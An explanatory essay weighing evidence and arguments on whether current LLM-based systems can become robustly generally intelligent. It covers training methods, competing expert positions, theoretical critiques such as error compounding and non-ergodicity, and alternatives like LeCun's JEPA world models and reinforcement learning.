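# Can current AI systems become robustly intelligent? The evidence on the path to more capable AI

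## What the disagreement is about

Today's leading AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, are built on large language models (LLMs). Developers train an LLM, a type of neural network, to predict the next piece of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Researchers disagree about how capable such systems can become. Some expect that with more computing power and steady refinement they will match people across a wide range of mental tasks, which is roughly what "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means. Others think the approach lacks something that refinement will not add.

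Both sides gained evidence in November 2026. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, while *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the proof amazing but likened it to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov, which he described as brute force applied to a special purpose that generalised to little else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, instead expects the same methods to work on anything one can definitely test, including improving AI. His comment is reproduced in *Claude and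 Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both men take the result seriously, but they disagree about how much of the world resembles mathematics, where a computer can check every step of an answer.

People who argue about AI often conflate three questions: whether current methods can produce robust intelligence at all, how fast capability is growing, and how useful the systems already are. Answering one doesn't settle the others. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith hold that no machine will ever reach AGI, yet their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) calls LLMs "very effective and efficient" in software engineering, provided that someone carefully reviews the output. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes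 "economic skeptics" who may expect AGI-level capability soon but still put economic transformation in the 2040s or later, because factories, regulators and office routines change slowly.

The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. At a 50% success rate, this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. This trend describes the pace of past progress, but Sarma and colleagues warn that extending such a trend assumes continuity and cannot predict a plateau or a breakthrough. Their own report is a small example of LLMs being useful without being reliable. LLMs drafted most of the text, and the human researchers had to remove citations to papers that did not exist, but they still judged that the arrangement let a small team work faster.

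### How developers make and use a current system

A language model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that set the strength of its connections. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them and GPT-3 had 175 billion. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the network processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet and digitised books. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly, so that the network would have given a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. After enough corrections, the weights hold a great deal of information about language and the world that people describe in it.

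A freshly pretrained network continues text but does not dependably answer requests, so developers train it again. At first, people mostly rewarded the answers they liked. Developers now increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts a programming task or a mathematical proof, a program checks the result, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, credits RLVR with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. Most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining. RLVR also requires an automatic way to check results, which is why Marcus and Yudkowsky both emphasize what a computer can test.

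Both kinds of training change a model's weights, which normally stop changing once the model is released. A user who explains something to a released model changes only its input text, and the explanation is lost when that text is removed, unless outside software saves it.

Inference-time reasoning and the harness can raise performance further. Inference-time reasoning is extra computation while the model answers. The model writes out intermediate steps and uses them to predict what comes next, so it can do far more work on a hard question than on an easy one. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, dates the start of the period in which this technique defined new models to September 2024. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and passes its actions to the outside world.

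A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that engineers build around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive environments in which a system must work out the goal and the rules without written instructions. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Anyone who claims that LLMs cannot do something therefore has to say whether they mean the bare model or the model with its harness.

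### What "smart" can mean

Much of the disagreement depends on which of several meanings of intelligence people are using. The simplest is skill on tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) uses a definition of this kind, describing AGI as "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do with a computer. He judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard in November 2026, with gaps that have become harder to describe now that simple errors no longer account for them. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs.

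François Chollet, who devised the original ARC test, objected to this way of thinking in 2019. He argued that a developer can produce skill with enough training data, so a high score need not indicate intelligence. He proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead, meaning how little experience a system needs to become good at something new. Driving illustrates the difference. According to the Transformer article, its author qualified for a Florida licence after 50 supervised hours. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Waymo's system may be the more skilled driver, but it ranks far lower on Chollet's measure because it needed so much more experience.

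Robustness means performing reliably when a task is reworded, altered or unlike those in training. A system can be highly skilled but not very robust if its skill depends on familiar conditions. Sarma and colleagues treat robustness as the observation most likely to settle whether current methods are enough. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so the informative result would be whether the gains carry over to tasks that are really new.

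Researchers also disagree about how broad a system's abilities must be. Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, asks for every cognitive capability that people have, including the highest creativity of scientists and artists. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set a much lower bar, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Krakauer points out that psychologists already use "general intelligence" as a technical term, which concerns the correlation between abilities, not their number. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. When he ran the same analysis on LLMs, using four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when the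 reasoning models arrived. Models had grown more capable and, on this measure, more specialised. Krakauer treats the drop as only suggestive because the later group contained just four models.

GPT-6 Astra, the system with the near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 result, did less well on jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that it earned 65% of the marks on average. The two results are compatible because the tests require different abilities. An ARC environment is small and has a definite goal for the player to discover, while planning research requires gathering scattered context and judging what is worth doing. Someone who cares about quick learning in unfamiliar surroundings and someone who wants to hand over a job can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model,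 each with good evidence.

### How the field got here

The argument is older than LLMs. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a brain-inspired algorithm that adjusts the strength of its connections with experience. The *New York Times* predicted that such a machine would one day walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. By 1971 most of the field had turned to writing down human knowledge as explicit rules. In one 1970s project, researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then statements. Such programs were easy to inspect, but they broke easily and lacked any knowledge that experts could not put into words.

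Learning networks returned to the front of the field in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition system on which Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, worked. The transformer, the network design behind current LLMs, appeared in 2017, and developers soon found that they could improve it mainly by making it bigger, a strategy known as scaling. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton concluded from decades of reversals in the field that general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human ways of thinking. Sutskever has since called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. After that, he said in 2025, it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers." Confident people on both sides have been wrong before, since enthusiasts for the perceptron promised far too much and the critics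 who abandoned it gave up on the ancestor of every LLM.

### Four positions

Landgrebe and Smith take the most sweeping view. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living organism in changing surroundings, that mathematics can only partly model, and that computers can run only mathematical models. They have held this position since their book first came out, when Smith said in the University at Buffalo's announcement, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. In October 2026 they conceded that flawed benchmarks do not prove their thesis, since a bad test cannot show that a capability is absent.

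Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that machines can reach human-level intelligence but that LLMs will not get them there. He said so at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, and Hassabis expressed a milder version of the same doubt that week. Kahn (2026) compares their remarks in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. LeCun said that LLMs have done well "because language is easy", and he cited the absence of household robots as evidence that the physical world is not. In his view, LLMs lack a world model, an internal representation of how an environment works that lets a system predict the results of its actions. He had left Meta two months earlier to build one. He disputes the method more than the date, having said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade",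 and possibly much longer.

Others want a different approach for other reasons. Defenders of scaling like to cite Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", but Sutton sees trial and error as the source of intelligence. He inspired his former doctoral student David Silver, who raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for a rival company that plans to train systems without imitating human data at all. Marcus has doubted for years that deep learning is enough. In November 2026 he wrote that the Riemann proof did not amount to AGI, because AGI would not have needed a human mathematician to guide the process.

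Hassabis holds a position between the camps, and his view has shifted. At Davos he called current systems "nowhere near" AGI and said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". He said they still lacked the ability to learn from a few examples, continuous learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He nevertheless gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade. He added that an AI would have to come up with breakthrough conjectures of its own, not just prove existing ones. The Riemann proof does not meet that condition, because it settled a conjecture from 1859. In a podcast interview that Transformer quoted some months later, he said existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%.

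The remaining position is that extending current methods will be enough. Speaking alongside Hassabis at Davos, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. The first deadline is January 2027. He expects models that are good at coding and research to help produce their own successors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in September 2026, saying of AGI and GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society noted that he gave no definition, test or threshold, which makes his claim hard to check. Mollick gave a fairly modest definition, and two months later he still found a newer model slightly short of it.

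Most of these people have a financial or career stake in the answer. Amodei and Brockman sell LLMs, while LeCun and Silver have each raised more than $1 billion on the premise that something else will do better. Their predictions show what each side is committed to, but are weak evidence that it is right.

The difference between Hassabis's view and Amodei's is also smaller than it looks. When Sarma and colleagues describe the case for scaling, they already count tools, step-by-step reasoning and incremental changes to the network's design as "current methods". RLVR and inference-time reasoning were additions to simply pretraining ever larger models. A sceptic from 2022 can call them the missing ideas, while an optimist can call them ordinary engineering. If someone gives models a lasting memory next year, both could claim to have been right. LeCun, and even more so Landgrebe and Smith, have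 less room for such reinterpretation, because they say that something in the systems' structure, or in the mathematics behind them, stands in the way.

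## Arguments from theory that current systems fall short

A sound theoretical argument could show that LLMs will fall short without anyone having to build and test the next one. Critics have offered several arguments whose core reasoning is valid, but most have one weak premise, which either describes a simpler system than the ones people now use or applies equally to people.

### Whether mathematics can model a mind

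Landgrebe and Smith make the most ambitious argument, which would rule out AGI on any computer. Its premises are that computers can run only mathematical models and that mathematics can only partially model complex systems, such as living people.

A "complex" system, in the technical sense used here, evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, responds differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. An aircraft engine is complicated rather than complex, and engineers can write equations that capture its behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith add that a partial model will not produce intelligence, because intelligence depends on the whole organism working. They give the example of intoxication, which impairs the brain's functioning even though it disturbs only part of the brain's workings.

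The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one long history gives the same averages as many histories taken together. In a non-ergodic process, these averages may differ. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps going will win about as often as they lose, and so will lose about 5% of their wealth a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. Machine learning assumes that the situations a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing new distributions, so good performance on past data doesn't guarantee good performance in the future.

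The missing guarantee is a real limitation, but a system without one may still work. Non-ergodicity alone does not put a process beyond computers, because a few lines of code can simulate the gamble perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, so their case depends on those systems having too few regularities for any model to capture. But they also say that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic situations without preparation, and as materialists they hold that brains are physical systems. If they are right on both points, a physical system already does what they think no machine can do.

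The usual reply is that brains are physical and physical systems are computable, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. This relies on the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They also say that nobody can obtain the equations and starting state needed to simulate a brain, which would have to cover roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the environment around them. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment.

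The difficulty of measuring 10²⁶ particles is a strong objection to copying a brain, but LLM developers are not trying to copy one, and aeroplanes fly without being models of birds. The single-trajectory objection is much weaker, because every person is also a single trajectory. An exact simulation of a capable person would be as capable as that person, whether or not it could forecast the world. Landgrebe and Smith accept that their thesis is compatible with simulation being possible in principle, so the thesis is about which models people can obtain.

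Defenders of neural networks sometimes cite another theorem, that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. This does not settle whether neural networks can become robustly intelligent. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, the theorem does not show that training will find the right network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function.

A claim about which models we can obtain is at least testable. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, applied the same reasoning to conversation, arguing that dialogue varies too much for anyone ever to collect enough data to train a machine to converse convincingly. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants talk for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then say which was human. Participants picked GPT-4.5, which had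 been instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time. This result counts heavily against Landgrebe and Smith's claim about data. It does not refute their thesis, because they denied only that machines could master dialogue "in its full generality" and had already rejected Turing's own test as a criterion.

Landgrebe and Smith now predict that machines will fail on continually renewed tests because machines cannot cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. Yet Claude and Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which cannot have been in Claude's training material because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that formal mathematics has fixed rules and social life does not, but that reply gives up much of their original claim. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares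 AI's emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which emulates the weather only partially. People still plan around forecasts, and the argument gives no way to calculate how good a partial emulation can get.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Angshul Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, asks whether a system can be generally intelligent in itself, and concludes that it cannot. Majumdar writes AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), meaning that an agent A counts as AGI relative to a family of tasks T, a distribution μ that sets how often each task comes up, a performance measure Π and a budget B of computation, time and other resources. The agent has to satisfy nine conditions. The simplest is breadth:

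P[Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ] ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn from μ

In words, the agent must reach the pass mark θ on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the highest failure rate allowed.

Several of the results come from changing the task distribution μ without changing the agent. If the agent fails some task, that task can be mixed into the old distribution with weight η, so that μ′ = (1 − η)μ + η(the failed task). Once η is larger than δ, the failure rate the definition allows, the agent no longer meets the breadth condition. For example, if δ is 5% and the agent succeeded at every task in μ, it stops being "general" when the failed task makes up more than 5% of the new distribution. Majumdar describes the necessary shift as "arbitrarily small", but the proof covers only shifts larger than δ. A much smaller shift is enough only if the agent was already failing nearly as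 often as the definition allows. If an opponent may choose any distribution over a finite list of tasks, the average score that the agent can guarantee is its score on its worst task.

Majumdar also states that no robustness guarantee can hold under a change, such as rewording, that hurts performance on any measurable share of tasks. The proof mistakenly uses the inequality 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which is true only when the tolerated failure rate, δ, is zero. A guarantee that tolerates failures on 5% of tasks still holds if rewording hurts performance on 1% of tasks.

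Under one of the theorems, the expected gap between an agent's average score on n practice tasks and its score on fresh tasks from the same distribution is at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much information the trained agent retains about the practice tasks. An agent that has memorised little about them should therefore do nearly as well on new tasks of the same kind, which is reassuring for people who test AI.

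Majumdar's strongest conclusion is that no program can take the description of any agent and always decide correctly whether that agent is AGI. This relies on Rice's theorem, a classic result that no program can settle non-trivial questions about the behaviour of all other programs. Majumdar infers that an AI cannot certify its own generality, or its successor's, in this way. But the theorem only rules out a single infallible method for all possible agents. Engineers could still prove something about a particular agent, or test it on a sample of tasks and accept some chance of error. If the list of tasks were finite and each had a time limit, they could in principle run them all.

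The same limits apply to people. Majumdar points out that human competence fits a narrow range of natural and cultural conditions, and that people fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine. An accountant whose job suddenly became flying helicopters would also fail the breadth condition. Medical boards cannot examine a doctor on every possible patient, so they test a sample and accept the remaining risk. The theorems therefore cannot show that LLMs lack a generality that people have, though they do show that calling a system "AGI" means little until someone names the tasks. Majumdar goes further and calls AGI timelines "category errors", but a forecaster can answer that objection by specifying the tasks, the pass mark and the budget.

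### Errors that compound

LLMs are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each conditioned on the text so far. LeCun's best-known argument is that this makes longer answers less likely to be correct. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the errors are independent, and no later token can bring the answer back, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun's slides, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, include the proviso "assuming independence of errors", which he called "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

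If a model makes an error on one step in a thousand, its chance of completing a thousand-step task without error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Treating this as its chance of success assumes that errors are permanent. If the model, or a program that checks its work, catches and repairs 90% of the errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.0001 and the chance of success rises to about 90%.

Repair at a fixed rate only postpones the problem, though, and at 10,000 steps the chance is back to 37%. The chance improves much more if the system can return to a mistake long after making it. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) describes a process that moves between being on track and off track. If an on-track run strays with probability e at each step and an off-track run recovers with probability r, the chance of being on track settles at r/(r + e).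 With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, it never falls below about 91%, however long the run. Miranda proposes measuring which curve real systems follow when they work with a strict checker.

The assumptions of independence and a constant error rate are also doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context. The others tend to become easier to predict as text accumulates. If the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the text, reliability falls more slowly than LeCun's formula implies. The paper also cites an experiment in which sampling several answers and taking the majority raised scores on a school mathematics benchmark by 17.9 percentage points, because the attempts made different errors. Voting does not help when the model lacks a fact, since every attempt then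 fails in the same way. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark, so the slower decline they predict is still conjecture.

Some researchers still take the original worry seriously. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats the inability to undo an early error as the main structural weakness of autoregressive generation. An ordinary LLM cannot delete a token it has written, but it can write that an earlier step was wrong and continue from a corrected version, and the user usually cares only about the final answer.

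How well repair works depends on the task. Subhabrata Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives an exponential decline from the assumption that later tokens never undo an error, then shows that an outside checker can slow it. Checking works well for computer code, where many mistakes, such as a missing bracket or a wrong data type, show up close to where they occur. It helps little with a poem, because whether a word is right can depend on lines not yet written. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, similarly argue that LLMs reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, which already have rigorous abstractions. LeCun's argument remains serious for long tasks in which nobody can recognise a mistake until the end. It fails as a general verdict on LLMs, and it is hard to reconcile with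 the lengthening time horizons that METR measured unless error rates have kept falling or repair has kept improving.

### Capacities that people have

Other critics argue that robust intelligence requires a capacity that current systems lack and that more of the same training will not supply. The most familiar such capacity is learning from few examples. A Florida learner driver's 50 supervised hours come to 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's system has driven more than 130,000 times as far on real roads, though nobody knows how few miles would have been enough.

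A learner driver, however, has already spent years watching objects move and guessing what other people will do, and evolution prepared her for both. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites an account by Brenden Lake and colleagues of what a human-like learner must start with, including intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and the ability to combine concepts. On this view, the right comparison for a model's pretraining is evolution and childhood together, not 50 hours of lessons.

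That explains much of the human advantage, but the advantage remains. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, which is too little for a detailed record of experience. Evolution instead passed on a good way of learning, which also works for activities, like driving, that no distant ancestor tried. A machine without something comparable may need a huge amount of new experience for each unfamiliar job.

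Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, gave a different reply in a public debate with LeCun. According to notes on the debate in Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, Brown argued that learning efficiently isn't everything. Chess programs play far more games than any person and end up superhuman. This reply works best where experience is plentiful, as in games and simulations. Rare diseases and decisions that a company makes only once provide few examples to learn from.

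LeCun's own figures complicate the efficiency argument. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported his estimate that an LLM trains on about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. That is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 2 megabytes a second, the rate given in TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?*, the child's eyes have also delivered about 10¹⁴ bytes. By this measure, the child has learned from about as much data as the LLM, but the data is of a different kind, which is an argument about grounding rather than efficiency.

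The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness built an earlier debate around the argument that LLMs' understanding has fundamental limits if thinking and meaning require a connection to the senses and the outside world and LLMs lack that connection. Lex Fridman objected in his interview with LeCun that text contains the connection indirectly, since a reader of enough jokes about knocked-over mugs would learn that mugs fall and break. LeCun answered that people rarely write down what everyone learned as a baby, so most of that knowledge is missing from text. He also thinks token prediction cannot be extended to video to fix this, because a model can give a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary but not to every possible next moment of a video. He prefers designs that predict abstract features of a scene.

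In the debate, Adam Brown cited a Google system that did better than all but about a dozen contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems it had never seen. LeCun said that an LLM would never be able to clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher. Each example does little to rebut the other, because one tests mathematical reasoning and the other tests physical skill. In April 2026 LeCun was still calling LLMs "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026). The grounding argument is therefore a better reason to doubt household robots than to doubt office software. Many current models also train on images, which weakens the premise that they know only words. Whether text alone can produce an internal model of the world is an empirical question.

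Critics also say that a system trained to predict will not grasp cause and effect. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, and a system that only observes might never learn the difference. Text, however, contains many reports from people who did intervene, such as drug trial results and repair manuals. RLVR also lets a model act, by running a program and seeing what happens. LeCun himself told Fridman that babies learn a great deal in their first months, when they can only watch, so his case cannot depend on action being necessary.

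Continual learning is a clearer gap, because a released model's weights normally stop changing. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed, his former student, argue for the "big world hypothesis": the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. Continuing to train a model risks catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task damages performance on old ones. Subhabrata Majumdar derives that the damage is greater when the tasks share less structure. But Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", and he and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. They object to how developers train models today, and they expect to overcome the problem. Memory stored outside the weights is already a partial substitute for continual learning. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3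 jumped when the harness preserved the model's earlier reasoning.

Bakshi combines many such requirements into a list of 23, argues that none reduces to another, and concludes that scaling alone cannot produce AGI. The conclusion does not follow, because one process can improve distinct capacities, as running improves both speed and endurance. A critic of scaling would also have to show that no single training process can improve several of the required capacities at once.

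### Limits in theory and in practice

Subhabrata Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), the share of the uncertainty about the desired output Y that the input X resolves. The ceiling is 1 for a formal proof or a fully specified program. It is lower for a short story because the prompt leaves out what the reader will like, and scaling cannot recover information that the model never receives. The same ceiling applies to every design that sees only the prompt and would apply to a human writer with the same prompt, though more context can raise it for either.

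Theory has been much less useful for predicting the limits of practical systems. In the 2024 interview, LeCun called the reasoning of LLMs primitive because they spend a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the question. He expected systems that could plan and spend more computation on harder problems to have a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs. Six months later, developers began releasing reasoning models, which still predicted one token at a time but could spend more computation on hard questions. LeCun had identified a real limit on models that answer immediately, but nobody could infer from it how much a model could do if it wrote more before answering.

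## Proposed alternatives to scaling language models

A working system would be better evidence against LLMs than any of these arguments, and investors have given LeCun and Silver more than $2 billion in total to build one. LeCun wants to change what a model predicts. Silver wants models to learn from their own experience instead of human writing, and Marcus wants them to reason with explicit symbols. Other researchers want models to keep learning after release. These proposals are compatible with one another, and LLM developers have already adopted parts of some of them.

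### Predicting an abstract description

LeCun calls his design the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An LLM predicts words, and many video generators predict pixels. In a JEPA, a network called the encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and a second network predicts other embeddings. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) illustrates the benefit with a field of grass. A model that predicts pixels has to predict the position of every blade, while an embedding can leave out the blades and keep the path of a moving object.

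*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives a training loss for a robot's JEPA. Slightly simplified, it is:

‖P(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

Here oₜ is what the robot observes now, aₜ is its action and oₜ₊₁ is what it observes next. E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The first term measures how far the predicted embedding is from the embedding of what actually happened. If this were the only term, the encoder could give every scene the same embedding. The error would then be zero, but the model would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. The second term, R, penalises collapse, and λ sets the size of the penalty. LLMs avoid the problem because their prediction targets come from the text.

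V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and his colleagues built at Meta, instead prevents collapse by making the predictor match embeddings from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly follow the first copy's. The team trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip. They then froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the arm's movements, without task labels or rewards for success.

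A person gives the resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, a picture of the goal. The system samples 800 possible actions, predicts the embedding that each would lead to, and keeps the actions whose predicted embeddings are closest to the goal's. It samples again around those, for ten rounds in all. The arm then carries out the chosen action, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that were not in the training data. They compared it with Octo, an existing robot model that they had trained further to imitate recorded movements. Each figure below is the success rate over 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

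| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

A second comparison tested LeCun's case for abstraction more directly. The team replaced V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video-generation model. Planning each action took four minutes with Cosmos, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, and the robot never succeeded at picking up and placing an object using Cosmos. The comparison somewhat favours JEPA, because Cosmos was so slow that the team used it to evaluate only a tenth as many actions. But speed is one of the advantages LeCun promised, and a robot that takes four minutes to plan each movement has little practical use.

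The demonstration was also narrower than the success rates suggest. For picking up and placing, the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the gripped object and one of the object near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. The system's predictions became less accurate the further ahead it predicted, the same compounding of errors that LeCun criticizes in LLMs. V-JEPA 2-AC handles this by taking a new picture after every action, much as a programming model does by running its code.

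JEPA models also improve with scale. More video, a larger encoder, longer training and higher resolution together raised V-JEPA 2's average accuracy on six recognition tests by four percentage points, to 88.2%. Oliver Cameron, head of the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Training data may be harder to find than it was for LLMs. The most useful video shows ordinary tasks from a person's own viewpoint, and companies are paying people to cook and do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

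LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has reported mostly small-scale research. LeWorldModel, which he developed with researchers at Meta and the Mila institute in Montreal, has about 15 million parameters and trains directly from pixels with only the two loss terms above. French Tech Journal reports that the model plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pretrained models. Other groups have started to improve on it. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that packs the most useful information into the first part of the embedding and succeeded more often than the original. The test problems in this research are simple, though. In *LePlanner* (2026), they include steering through a doorway and moving a jointed arm into a given position.

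AMI's most striking robot result is a planner that succeeded at 70% of pick-and-place tasks without extra training data, according to French Tech Journal. V-JEPA 2-AC averaged 72.5% across tasks with a cup and a box, so the new result is an advance only if the planner needed less help, for example if it worked without pictures of intermediate goals. AMI has also developed H-JEPA, which plans at several levels of abstraction at once. This is a sensible way to remove the need for those pictures, since the upper level could set the intermediate goals itself.

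LeCun's supporters hope that a model of cause and effect will be useful for much more than controlling robot arms. It might let a system break a task such as "launch in a new market" into steps and predict the result of each, as an office worker does. AMI's results on video and robots do not test that idea. In September 2026, AMI's vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

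### Learning from experience

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives observations and occasional rewards, tries actions, and learns which ones lead to more reward. One reason to take Sutton's faith in trial and error seriously is temporal difference learning, an algorithm that he and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s and that neuroscientists later found at work in the brain's dopamine system. It updates V(s), the agent's estimate of how much reward will follow from situation s:

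V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

The agent moves from situation s to a new situation, s′, and receives reward r. The learning rate α sets how far it revises its estimate for s. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, then at 50% one move later. With α = 0.1, it lowers its estimate for the earlier position to 59%. The program learns this way before the game ends and without a teacher.

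AlphaZero, which Silver and his colleagues built at DeepMind in 2017, is the most persuasive case for learning without human examples. It started with only the rules of a game and an untrained network. Given a position, the network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search program used those outputs to look several moves ahead and choose a move. AlphaZero played itself repeatedly this way. After each batch of games, training shifted the move probabilities towards the moves the search had chosen, and the estimates towards the actual results. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. The same algorithm defeated champion programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

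Games are an unusually easy case. The rules give a perfect simulation, so an agent can play millions of games quickly and cheaply. Every game ends, and the score shows who won. Even when both players move at random, one will sometimes win, so a beginner has something to learn from. By contrast, a beginner who mixes chemicals at random will not find a new medicine, and each attempt takes time and money.

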